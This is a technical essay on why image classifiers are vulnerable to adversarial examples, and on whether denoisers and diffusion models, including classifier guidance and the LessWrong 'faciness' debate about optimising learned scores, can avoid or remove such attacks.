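Photographs lie only approximately in a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues calculated that 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The images still vary slightly in the other 2,856, so the weights in those directions get a weak gradient.

Tanay and Griffin argue that training can tilt the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes, so far that it passes close to nearly every example. If the data vary little in the direction of the tilt, the classifier loses almost no accuracy. In one of their calculations, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the classifier's labels, but it brings the boundary to about a sixth of its former distance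 from a typical example.

They showed that overfitting can cause such a tilt. They replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure static and trained the SVM again. With suitable regularisation, the boundary barely tilted, and an attack still had to alter the image visibly to change its label. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted every training image, including the static, by using tiny accidental differences between them. The boundary tilted by about 87 degrees, and a faint pattern that looked like noise was enough to change the label.

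This mechanism needs at least some variation in the data. On MNIST, the SVM's decision boundary never tilted along directions in which the digits do not vary at all. Training an SVM keeps its weights as small as possible, so the weights along those directions are zero, whereas a network that starts from random weights keeps its initial weights there.

Tanay and Griffin conjectured that deep networks suffer from the same kind of overfitting. Kindermans and Staats's curve classifier is a problem for this view. Its training never repeated a drawing, so it can hardly have memorised chance features of a small training set, yet it was easy to attack. But a boundary could also lean without overfitting, if a direction in which the data vary only slightly carries real information about the label.

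### Fragile patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many directions carry information about the label. They define a feature as a pattern in the data that helps to predict the label. Some features are "non-robust", meaning that they predict the label well on ordinary images but a tiny change can reverse them. People don't notice these features, an example of which would be a faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. Ordinary training uses any pattern that lowers the loss, so the network learns these patterns along with ears and whiskers.

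The main experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* used a training set in which almost every label looked wrong to a person. The researchers altered each image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. In one version, the swaps were consistent, so every dog was labelled "cat" and every cat "bird". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images. According to the paper's blog version, it labelled 44% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

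A network that had learned only what people see in those training images would have labelled every dog in the test set a cat and scored close to zero. So the invisible changes must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class.

The toy example would give the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues found. In the toy example, an attacked input whose first coordinate is +1 gets the label −1. A new classifier that starts from small weights and trains on such inputs learns a negative weight for the first coordinate. The other 1,000 coordinates are zero in ordinary data, so the new classifier gets every unaltered input wrong. Leftover initial weights therefore cannot explain their result.

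*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers tried removing fragile features from the training images. Networks trained on the modified images were less vulnerable to new attacks but also less accurate on natural images. This suggests that some of the accuracy of ordinary networks comes from the same patterns that attackers use.

None of this shows that every attack works through fragile features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that do not directly add or remove features of the data, and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. The attack in the toy example is a bug in this sense.

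### Attacks that work on several networks

The bug and fragile-feature explanations lead to different predictions about whether an attack on one network will also fool another. If a second toy classifier starts training from its own random weights, the attack on the first works no better on it than a random change, and typically moves its score by only 0.06. If adversarial examples came only from random gaps, attacks would almost never transfer between networks.

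Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues computed attacks on an adversarially trained network and applied them to an ordinary one, which misclassified 40.9% of the attacked digits, compared with about 1% of unaltered ones. Fragile features explain this transfer better than separately drawn random weights do. Different networks learn these features because, as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* points out, they contain useful information that is reliably present in real data. Boundary tilting can also produce transfer if the low-variance directions belong to the dataset as a whole, but not if each network overfits to different chance patterns.

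Random gaps may still cause attacks that fool only one network. An attacker with full access to a network can use such attacks too, so we can't infer from the success of white-box attacks how common each kind of attack is.

### Too many features for the space

Two recent papers trace adversarial examples to the way networks store features. A layer that computes 512 numbers has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but a network may need to represent many more features than that. It can do so by letting the directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. If feature i has the direction $v_i$ and the strength $a_i$, then reading off feature j gives

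$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The second term is interference from the other features. In an ordinary image, few features are active at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many features in a combination that makes the interference add up.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 hidden units. When each feature appeared less often in the data, the networks packed in more features and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training made them pack in fewer. In a full-sized image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition directly. They could show only that the internal activations of adversarially trained versions were easier to break down into separate features, which is an indirect sign of less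 overlap.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) applied the idea to transfer, where an attack made for one network also works on another. Its small networks had to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input, and a program could recompute the correct answer after any change. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and how often they transferred depended on correlations in the data. When the input values were independent, each network arranged its overlapping features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlations between pairs of classes raised this to 33%. When correlations linked all the classes, separately trained networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement,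 and 98% of attacks transferred.

This version of the sparse-data argument does not depend on leftover random weights. Stevinson and colleagues expect these attacks to leave the data manifold, because natural images do not activate features in those combinations. The training loss is an average over natural images, so it barely penalises the interference. Because the data also shape the overlaps, different networks can share the same weakness. Gorton and Lewis argue that this explains the mislabelled images too, since an attack would consist of interfering combinations of features that are useful on ordinary images.

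The evidence from real images is less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output and compared the overlap between classes with the effect of attacks on each class's score. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The two-dimensional version was also much less accurate on clean images (58.7% against 89.3%). Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

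Their results also suggest that regularisation may force features to overlap more even as it shrinks leftover weights. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a form of L2 regularisation) reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the same correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. However, the correlation measures how well the overlaps predict an attack's pattern, not how easily the attack succeeds.

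### How much of image space does a class occupy?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample the set for "cat", they started from random static and followed the gradient until the network was confident that it was a cat. They then estimated the number of dimensions in which the samples vary, using the participation ratio

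$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the principal directions of the samples. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction, and equals the total number of dimensions if it is the same in every direction.

In a standard CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 0%, the region assigned to a class had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region extending in so many directions comes close to every image, so an attacker can always reach it with a small change. Across 18 networks, the number of dimensions fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 in the most robust ones. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71%, some samples from the classes with the fewest dimensions looked like horses, dogs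 and deer, while samples from the standard network looked like static.

The correlation does not show that high dimension causes the errors. Each sample starts as new random noise, which already varies in every dimension. If a small change is enough to make the network classify the noise as a cat, the finished samples will also vary in nearly every dimension. The measured dimension is therefore closely linked to the distance to the region because of how the samples are made.

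High dimension alone is also not enough to make a classifier vulnerable. If we set the 1,000 leftover weights in the toy example to zero, the region for the label +1 still fills half of the 1,001-dimensional space, but an attacker must now move the first coordinate by more than 1. However, we would expect what Salvatore and colleagues describe if training never determines the network's answers on inputs unlike photographs, since ordinary training has no examples of static labelled "not a cat".

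### Would more data help?

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues made a general claim in the title of their 2018 paper, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Whether more data would be enough depends on where the errors lie. A larger sample could remove the errors on the concentric spheres, because they lay among the data, but no number of ordinary samples will remove the errors in the toy example.

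The drawings of curves seem closer to the toy example. When Kindermans and Staats increased the training set from about 33,000 drawings to about 2 million, accuracy on unaltered drawings rose from 89.35% to 97.95%. But the classifier was still easy to attack even when they trained it on their full set of 66 million clean drawings. Adding noise to the drawings made it far more robust.

### Which accounts favour a denoiser?

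The accounts differ on whether cleaning an attacked image should restore its label. The predictions below follow from the proposed mechanisms, not from experiments with denoisers.

| Account | What the attacker uses | Should a denoiser help? |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover initial weights | Directions in which the data never vary | Yes. Undoing any movement in these directions removes the attack. |
| Boundary tilting | Directions in which the data vary little | Mostly. Noise swamps small variations, so a denoiser tends to flatten them, along with any information they carry. |
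| Linearity | Many small changes that add up | No clear prediction. It depends on the directions of the changes. |
| Fragile features | Real patterns that point to another class | Not reliably. An accurate denoiser should keep patterns that occur in real images. Enough noise would hide them, but at some cost in clean accuracy. |
| Superposition | Combinations of features that natural images lack | Partly. A denoiser may remove the combinations, but it is a network too and may have overlapping features of its own. |
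| High-dimensional class regions | A wrong class's region close to every image | Only if the region is further away for the denoiser and classifier together. |

The experiment with mislabelled images is the strongest reason not to expect denoising to correct all of these errors, because it shows that some attacks add patterns that an accurate model of photographs would preserve. The results on the noisy drawings are more encouraging, but the labels of those drawings depend on the shape of a curve, and the drawings may contain few of the fragile patterns found in photographs.

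Several mechanisms can also operate in the same network. Stevinson and colleagues note that an attack finds whichever weakness requires the smallest change. If a denoiser blocks attacks along the unused directions, an attacker can still exploit fragile features, though this may require a larger change. We should therefore expect denoising to make attacks harder but not impossible.

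## What does a denoiser learn that a classifier does not?

An ordinary classifier learns the correct answer only at its training images, whereas a denoiser also learns what to do in the space around them. To train a denoiser, one takes a clean image x, adds Gaussian noise with noise level σ, and has a network D estimate x from the noisy image $\tilde x = x + \sigma n$. Training lowers the average squared error

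$$\mathbb{E}\,\|D(\tilde x) - x\|^2 .$$

This takes no labels, and each photograph can supply any number of noisy copies.

No denoiser can reach zero error, because many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of those clean images, weighted by how probable each is given the noisy image. The ideal denoiser is therefore $D^*(\tilde x) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde x]$.

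### From removing noise to climbing the density

This average reveals in which direction the data become denser. The density of noisy images, $q_\sigma$, adds up a bell curve around every clean image:

$$q_\sigma(\tilde x) = \int p(x)\, \mathcal{N}(\tilde x;\, x,\, \sigma^2 I)\, dx .$$

The gradient of a bell curve centred on x is the curve itself multiplied by $(x - \tilde x)/\sigma^2$, so

$$\nabla q_\sigma(\tilde x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \int p(x)\, \mathcal{N}(\tilde x;\, x,\, \sigma^2 I)\,(x - \tilde x)\, dx .$$

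Now divide both sides by $q_\sigma(\tilde x)$. The left side becomes the gradient of the log-density, and the integral becomes the average of $x - \tilde x$ over the clean images that could have produced $\tilde x$, which is $D^*(\tilde x) - \tilde x$. Rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

$$D^*(\tilde x) = \tilde x + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log q_\sigma(\tilde x) .$$

The gradient in this formula is called the score, which is unrelated to the scores that a classifier gives to its classes. The gradient points towards more probable noisy images, so the ideal denoiser moves its input towards higher density, and moves it further when the noise level is higher.

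Networks can also learn the score directly. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, trained a network s to match $(x - \tilde x)/\sigma^2$, which points from the noisy image back to the clean one. If we set $D(\tilde x) = \tilde x + \sigma^2 s(\tilde x)$, their loss is the denoising loss divided by $2\sigma^4$, so at a fixed noise level the two tasks are the same. Many diffusion models instead predict the noise n, which is also the same task because subtracting σn from the noisy image leaves the clean one.

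### Why Song and Ermon added noise at many levels

Song and Ermon wanted to generate images by starting at a random point and following the score uphill. A random point almost always lies far from any photograph, so the score has to be accurate in regions with no data. They identified two obstacles to learning the score from clean images.

The score of clean data may not exist. If photographs lie exactly on a thin sheet, the density is zero everywhere else, and the gradient of its logarithm is undefined in directions that leave the sheet. Song and Ermon trained a network to estimate the score of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and the loss fell at first but then fluctuated irregularly. When they added noise with σ = 0.01 to pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the loss converged. People can hardly see noise that faint, but it gives every point in the space a density above zero.

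The other obstacle is the lack of examples. Training minimises an average over samples, so a region without samples has no effect on the result. Song and Ermon showed this in two dimensions with data from two round clusters, centred on (−5, −5) and (5, 5). They could compare the estimated score with the true one, which they knew, and found the estimate reliable only close to the cluster centres. This is the sparse-data explanation of adversarial examples, applied to a network that estimates the score instead of a classifier.

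Song and Ermon's solution was to add much more noise, which spreads the training samples into the empty regions. But heavy noise also blurs the distribution, so the score of heavily noised images differs from the score of photographs. They therefore used a series of noise levels, from one large enough to fill the gaps to one that barely changes the images. They trained a single network to estimate the score at every level, with σ as an extra input.

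A diffusion model also trains on images with many levels of noise, which puts them at many distances from the clean images, including the 1.74 that an attacker can reach on CIFAR-10 under the usual per-pixel limit. Kindermans and Staats used a single noise level for their curve classifier.

### The toy classifier with a denoiser in front

In the toy example with 1,001 coordinates, the ideal denoiser returns zero in each of the 1,000 unused coordinates, because no clean input has any other value there. This removes the attack that shifted each of them by 0.02, so the classifier's leftover weights on those coordinates no longer affect its output.

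The first coordinate, which carries the label, takes slightly more work. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, derived the ideal denoiser for a finite set of examples. It amounts to a weighted average of the examples $x_i$, with weights proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(-\|\tilde x - x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\big).$$

If +1 and −1 are equally common, the weighted average for a first coordinate with the value x is

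$$\frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2\sigma^2} - e^{-(x+1)^2/2\sigma^2}}{e^{-(x-1)^2/2\sigma^2} + e^{-(x+1)^2/2\sigma^2}} = \tanh\!\big(x/\sigma^2\big),$$

an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through zero at x = 0.

The attacked input still has +1 in its first coordinate. At σ = 0.5, the denoiser returns tanh(4) ≈ 0.999, so the classifier's score is almost exactly +1 and the label is correct again. At σ = 2, the denoiser returns tanh(0.25) ≈ 0.24. With this much noise, the original value could plausibly have been −1 or +1, so the best guess lies between them.

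The sign is still correct in that case, but only because the input contained no actual noise. Diffusion-based defences usually add noise before they remove it. The added noise pushes the first coordinate from +1 to below zero 2.3% of the time with σ = 0.5 and 31% of the time with σ = 2. The denoiser then returns a negative value and even a perfect classifier gives the wrong label, so too much noise removes the information about the label as well as the attack.

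Photographs vary slightly in nearly every direction, so a denoiser can't simply set some coordinates to zero. If the data follow a bell curve around zero with variance v in some direction, the ideal denoiser multiplies the noisy value by

$$\frac{v}{v + \sigma^2}.$$

In Tanay and Griffin's example of a tilted boundary, the data had a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. At σ = 0.1, the ideal denoiser keeps 99% of the value in the first direction but only 0.01% in the second. It would therefore remove almost all of an attack that relies on the second direction.

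### Would training the classifier on noise do the same?

Noisy inputs would give the toy classifier's leftover weights a gradient too, because the unused coordinates would no longer be zero, but the gradient would be very weak. With noise of σ = 0.02, the 1,000 weights of ±0.1 make a score of 1 fluctuate by about 0.06. Under the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$ for label y and score s, removing all these weights would lower the average loss by only about 0.0004, from 0.3137 to 0.3133.

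The same coordinates make up nearly all of a denoiser's task, since they contain 1,000 of the 1,001 noise values. A denoiser is trained on a correct value for every coordinate, whereas a classifier is trained on one label for the entire input. This may help explain why Goodfellow and colleagues gained so little from training a classifier on noise of the same size as the attack.

### Random displacements and chosen ones

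A denoiser trained on noise that fills a region may still have no training examples near an attack. In the toy example, the attack's 1,000 shifts all have the sign that lowers the classifier's score. Random noise matches all these signs with probability $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$, so no realistic amount of training would include such a case, even if the noise were exactly as long as the attack.

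The ideal denoiser doesn't need such a case, because it sets each unused coordinate to zero whatever the others are. But a trained network might mix the coordinates. Suppose it behaves like the ideal denoiser except that it adds a tenth of each unused coordinate, with a random sign, to its first output. At σ = 0.02, this adds a squared error of 1,000 × (0.1 × 0.02)² = 0.004, compared with a total of about 0.4 for the noise itself. This denoiser removes 99% of the noise, so it does very well on the training objective. Yet it has the same weakness as the classifier it was supposed to protect, because an attacker who changes each unused coordinate by 0.02, with signs chosen so that the effects add up, can shift the first output by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2, from +1 to −1.

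Tweedie's formula describes the ideal denoiser for the true distribution, but a network is trained on a finite set of images. At low noise levels, the ideal denoiser for the training set alone would replace any new photograph with the nearest training photograph. Suppose a noisy image is at a distance of 10 from one training image and 11 from another. The formula from Chen and colleagues gives the two training images similar weights at σ = 10, but at σ = 0.5 it gives the closer one about $10^{18}$ times the weight of the other. A useful denoiser has to generalise between its training examples, and as with a classifier, the data do not fully determine how it does so.

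Chen and colleagues found that a trained diffusion model had a much larger denoising error on attacked images than the ideal model. Their ideal model was fitted to the test images as well as the training images, so part of the difference comes from information that no trained model could have.

### How easily attacks mislead denoisers

An attacker can use gradients to increase a denoiser's error, just as they can a classifier's. In *Adversarial Transferability in Deep Denoising Models*, Ning, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied a version of PGD that makes a very small change to a noisy image to worsen the denoised result. In one of their examples, the denoiser DnCNN added false textures to areas that should have been smooth.

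The attacks transferred well between denoisers. Ning and colleagues computed attacks on DnCNN, a convolutional network, and applied them to SwinIR, a transformer-based network. They measured quality with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale on which a loss of 1 decibel (dB) means about 26% more squared error. Across 12 standard test images, SwinIR's average PSNR fell from 30.4 to 29.4 dB. The largest drop was 2.3 dB, or about 70% more squared error. Attacks also transferred between two copies of DnCNN, one trained on pictures of animals and the other on landscapes.

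Since neither the architecture nor the training images seemed to explain the transfer, Ning and colleagues attributed it to the Gaussian noise that all the denoisers had trained on. They argue that a small chosen change is enough to move the noise out of its typical set, which is the low-density explanation applied to noise instead of photographs. They report that training on a wider variety of noise made denoisers more robust and slightly improved their ordinary performance.

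The attacks did the most damage when they pointed in roughly the same direction as the noise already in the image. A change in that direction amplifies the existing noise, so some of the lost quality may simply come from a noisier input. The experiments measured the quality of the denoised image, not whether a classifier would still label it correctly. A loss of 1 dB could be harmless to a classifier or could form a pattern that changes the label.

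### Denoisers with a limit on their sensitivity

Shukla and Nair (2026), in *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration*, built a denoiser whose sensitivity has a proven limit. A function is contractive if there is a constant L below 1 such that

$$\|D(x) - D(z)\| \le L\,\|x - z\|$$

for all inputs x and z. An attacker who changes the input by a length of ε can then change the output by no more than ε. Strong denoisers without this limit, such as DnCNN and Restormer, can change by more. Restormer also lost quality when the researchers applied mild JPEG compression to the input.

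Their network has 30 layers. Each layer shrinks the fine detail in the image by a learned amount, then applies a convolution scaled according to the most it can stretch any input. Every layer is contractive, so the whole network is too.

The guarantee reduces denoising quality somewhat. On colour images, the contractive denoiser usually scored 0.8 to 1.5 dB below Restormer. Simpler ways of imposing a limit did far worse. Shukla and Nair rescaled the layers of DnCNN so that none could stretch its input, and at a noise level of 15/255 the resulting denoiser reached a PSNR of only about 25 dB on one standard image set. The noisy images have a PSNR of about 24.6 dB, so this denoiser removed almost no noise.

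The toy example suggests why a contractive denoiser has to lose some accuracy. At x = 0, halfway between the classes, the ideal curve tanh(x/σ²) has a slope of 1/σ², which is 4 at σ = 0.5. Even the ideal denoiser amplifies small changes there, because its output has to switch between −1 and +1. A contractive denoiser cannot amplify changes, so it cannot be ideal at any noise level below 1 in this example.

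A contractive denoiser may also fail to remove an attack. If its Lipschitz constant L is only slightly below 1, the change that reaches the classifier may be nearly as long as the original change, and ordinary classifiers already fail on changes of that length.

### Training a denoiser on attacks

If random noise almost never resembles an attack, one remedy is to include attacks in the denoiser's training. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a procedure that first adds noise to an image and then uses gradient steps to find a further change δ that increases the network's error. The network, which predicts noise, then trains on the loss

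$$\Big\|\,\epsilon_\theta(x + \sigma n + \delta) - n - \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\,\Big\|^2 ,$$

written here without the rescaling that such models apply to the image. The target counts the attack as part of the noise. If the network predicts it correctly, subtracting the predicted noise removes both and leaves x.

When a noise-predicting diffusion model is trained adversarially, its target has to change with the attack, whereas a robust classifier should give the same output for an image and its attacked version. Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2026), in *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?*, tried applying the classifier's rule to a diffusion model. Trained this way on CIFAR-10, the model had a very poor Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 356.9. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. They got much better results by requiring the predicted noise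 to change by the same amount as the noise in the input, a property called equivariance. This goal is still similar to the classifier's, because the model's estimate of the clean image should stay the same under attack.

Briglia and colleagues compared chosen and random changes directly. They trained models on CIFAR-10 with noise (σ = 0.1) added to 90% of the training images, then used FID to measure how far each model's output was from clean images. Ordinary training gave 58.1. Adding random changes during training gave 79.2, while adding chosen changes within the same size limit gave 24.7. At least for this task, the model learned something from chosen changes that it did not learn from random ones.

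They also attacked the models during generation by altering the partly denoised image at some or all of the 1,000 steps. When a PGD attack altered the image at a quarter of the steps, the ordinary model's FID was 55.7 and the adversarially trained model's was 22.7. When it altered the image at every step, the FIDs were 248.1 and 128.6, so neither model withstood the strongest attack.

Adversarial training took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training. When there were no attacks and the training data was clean, it also raised the FID on CIFAR-10 from 7.2 to 28.7, and the generated images lost fine detail. This matters for a defence because a classifier may need that detail to recognise the image.

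These attacks differ from those that a denoising defence would face. Briglia and colleagues let the attacker interfere with the steps inside the diffusion model, whereas someone attacking a classifier usually controls only the input image. They also measured how realistic the generated images were, so we can't tell from their results whether an adversarially trained denoiser is better at restoring the correct label of an attacked photograph.

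## Why might generation from pure noise avoid adversarial inputs?

The attacks on denoisers described above all require someone to choose a change to the input, but nobody chooses one when a diffusion model generates an image from pure noise.

The reverse process starts from noise that looks practically the same as a photograph buried in very strong noise, and the denoiser was trained on many such inputs. At each step, the denoiser estimates the clean image, and the sampler (the program that runs the reverse process) moves the noisy image part of the way towards that estimate. Many versions then add a little fresh noise. If the estimate is accurate, the result looks like a real photograph with slightly less noise than before, which is also the kind of input the denoiser was trained on. No step computes a classifier's output, so the process doesn't push the image towards a classifier's errors.

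Gradient ascent on a "face" score works differently. It also starts from noise, but repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\, \nabla_x \log p(\text{face} \mid x^t),$$

where p is a classifier's confidence that the image shows a face. Nothing in this formula favours images that look like photographs, and the "cats" that Salvatore and colleagues found with such a search still looked like static. A diffusion model can start from the same static and end with a picture of a cat, because the score of the noisy data leads it towards probable images.

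Even a perfect sampler would produce some images that a classifier mislabels. Its images would have the same distribution as real photographs, so the classifier would mislabel both at the same rate. An attacker could also alter a generated image to fool the classifier as easily as they could alter a real photograph.

### Where errors can build up

A real denoiser makes mistakes, and after the first step it works on its own earlier output. A mistake at one step can therefore make the next input slightly unlike anything in training, which can lead to a larger mistake.

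We can estimate how much this matters by comparing the trained denoiser D with the ideal one, D*. Suppose the sampler goes through the noise levels $\sigma_K > \dots > \sigma_1 > \sigma_0$ in steps short enough to treat as Gaussian. The relative entropy, a measure of how far the two processes differ, is then approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \mathrm{KL}_{\text{start}} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_{k-1}^2} - \frac{1}{\sigma_k^2}\right)\mathbb{E}\,\big\|D(\tilde x_k) - D^*(\tilde x_k)\big\|^2,$$

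where $\tilde x_k$ is a real photograph with noise of level $\sigma_k$. The first term covers the small difference between pure noise and a heavily noised photograph. The rest depends on the denoiser's average error on noisy photographs, which is what training reduces. By a standard inequality (Pinsker's), the chance of any particular kind of output differs between the two processes by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If that quantity is small, generated images are misclassified only slightly more often than real ones.

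This makes the pure-noise argument precise, but it requires a very accurate denoiser. If the denoiser has the same excess squared error e at every level down to σ = 0.01, the sum is about 5,000e. Keeping the difference in probability below 10 percentage points then requires e to be at most 0.000004 for the whole image. On CIFAR-10, the noise at that level has a squared length of about 0.31, so the excess error would have to be less than 1/75,000 of that. Real denoisers are presumably much less accurate, so the calculation shows how sampling could work but doesn't guarantee that it does.

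The formula also gives errors at low noise levels the most weight. Later steps can remove a faint spurious pattern that appears early, since they treat it as noise, but a pattern that the denoiser adds in the last step stays in the image. Classifiers can also be unduly sensitive to fine patterns.

### The dispute about "faciness"

An analogy by Katja Grace started a dispute on LessWrong, an online forum, about the difference between sampling and maximising a score. Some writers on AI had worried that a machine taught human values would miss one essential component, with disastrous results. Grace compared values to faces. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts her observation that image generators easily produce photorealistic faces and do not leave out the nostrils, which a programmer writing rules by hand might forget.

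Critics replied that searching for the image a trained network scores as most face-like would produce something that was not a face. Grace's defenders objected that image generators don't search this way. A diffusion model draws samples from a distribution of realistic pictures, and training it for longer makes the pictures more realistic without maximizing any measure of "faciness". One commenter interpreted "most face-like" differently, set the random inputs of a face generator to zero, their most probable value, and got an ordinary face.

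The faces in Grace's example came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), not a diffusion model. A GAN trains a generator to fool a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. Training the generator is a search for images that score well with a classifier, but the discriminator keeps learning during the search. The critics pointed out that if the discriminator stops training while the generator continues, the generator eventually finds some defect in it, and the defenders answered that nobody has a reason to stop training the discriminator.

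The critics' second reply, about the point of Grace's analogy, was that a program that writes typical essays is of little use to someone who wants an excellent one. The most probable text might even be one word repeated to the end of the page. That person needs a reliable way to recognise excellence, even among essays written to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The defenders proposed sampling from the distribution of good essays instead. The critics regarded this as optimisation too, with a penalty for straying from typical text. The penalty keeps the results realistic but also rules out anything very unusual. As a test, the critics predicted that if a diffusion model were trained on every kind of image except faces, a classifier could hardly steer it into producing a good face.

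Selecting among a sampler's outputs can make adversarial images more common, but only by a limited amount. Suppose a fraction q of the outputs are adversarial, in the sense that a face classifier scores them highly although they show no face. If someone generates N images and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it is adversarial is at most Nq. If someone keeps only images that meet a condition C, the fraction that are adversarial is at most q/P(C). Mild selection is therefore harmless when q is tiny. But a condition that only one sample in a trillion meets could multiply that fraction by a trillion, and in this sense conditioning on a very rare outcome amounts to optimisation.

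In a related discussion, one commenter bet that the five highest-scoring faces out of 10,000 samples from a good generator would still be faces. Another replied that choosing one of 10,000 applies only about 14 bits of selection (10,000 lies between $2^{13}$ and $2^{14}$), which is safe if finding an adversarial example takes more bits than that. In the toy classifier with 1,000 leftover weights, shifting each unused coordinate by 0.02 flips the label only if more than 750 of the 1,000 shifts have the harmful sign. Random signs do this less than once in $10^{58}$ tries. Finding the attack by selection therefore takes about 195 bits, far more than 14, whereas a gradient gives all the harmful signs in a single step.

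Both sides were therefore right, but about different procedures. We have no reason to expect unguided samples to trigger a face classifier's rare errors. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* warns that being right on nearly all natural inputs doesn't make a function safe as the target of an enormous search for unnatural ones. Many image generators combine the two procedures.

### Steering the sampler with a classifier

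To generate an image of a chosen class y, one can steer the reverse process with a classifier's gradient. Bayes' rule gives

$$\nabla \log q_\sigma(\tilde x \mid y) = \nabla \log q_\sigma(\tilde x) + \nabla \log p(y \mid \tilde x),$$

where the first term on the right is the score of the noisy data and the second comes from the classifier. In practice, the second term usually gets a weight γ, the guidance scale. By Tweedie's formula, this changes the denoised estimate to

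$$D_\gamma(\tilde x) = D(\tilde x) + \gamma\,\sigma^2\, \nabla \log p(y \mid \tilde x).$$

At γ = 1 the formula is exact if the classifier's probabilities are correct. A larger γ shifts weight towards images on which the classifier is more confident. With γ = 10, an image with a confidence of 0.99 gets $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, times the weight of an equally probable image with a confidence of 0.90.

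The added term is the gradient that an attacker would use to make the classifier answer y. Ho and Salimans (2022) noticed this in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, and asked whether guided images might score well on some quality measures partly because the guidance acts as an attack on classifiers. (Their alternative dispenses with the classifier and steers with the difference between two denoising estimates, one of which takes the desired class into account.)

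In the toy example, a small step along the classifier's gradient raises the score in proportion to the sum of the squared weights. The first coordinate contributes 1 to this sum, and the unused coordinates contribute 1,000 × 0.1² = 10. So 91% of the increase comes from coordinates that carry no information about the label.

An ideal denoiser would remove this pattern by the end of the reverse process, but the pattern may already have disrupted the guidance. The classifier's gradient shrinks as its confidence rises, so the guidance can fade before the first coordinate is settled, and the finished example may belong to the wrong class.

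For photographs, an ideal denoiser leaves some of the classifier's influence in the image. Suppose the data follow a bell curve around zero with variance v in some direction, and the logarithm of the classifier's confidence has a constant slope g there. Guidance then multiplies the density by $e^{\gamma g x}$, and completing the square gives

$$-\frac{x^2}{2v} + \gamma g x = -\frac{(x - \gamma g v)^2}{2v} + \text{constant}.$$

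The average of the guided samples therefore moves by γgv. If the data barely vary in a direction, guidance barely moves the samples along it, even if the classifier's slope is steep. This largely removes the effect of leftover weights and tilted boundaries. Guidance can still move samples along fragile features, because real photographs vary along them.

### What makes a good guide?

At high noise levels, an ordinary classifier also receives inputs unlike any it was trained on. With σ = 0.5, noise in the unused coordinates makes the toy classifier's score fluctuate by about 1.6, although the signal is only 1. It mislabels 27% of the noisy inputs, while a classifier that ignores those coordinates would mislabel 2.3%.

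*End to End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace, 2023) describes two usual remedies. One is to train a new classifier on noisy images, so that its gradients are accurate at every noise level. The other is to give an ordinary classifier the denoiser's one-step estimate of the finished image. That estimate is an average over many possible images, so early in the process it is blurred and the resulting gradients can point the wrong way.

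In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers trained without noisy images. "Robust" in the title refers to noise from the diffusion process, not to attacks. On three image sets, including the celebrity faces of CelebA, these classifiers lost much of their accuracy when the images were noisy, and their gradients were unstable. The researchers stabilised the gradients by using the one-step denoised estimate and averaging the gradients over successive steps.

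The toy example suggests why the denoised estimate helps. The gradient passes through the denoiser, and the ideal denoiser always returns zero in the unused coordinates, so the gradient there is also zero. The leftover weights therefore cannot influence the guidance, though they may still have some influence with a trained denoiser.

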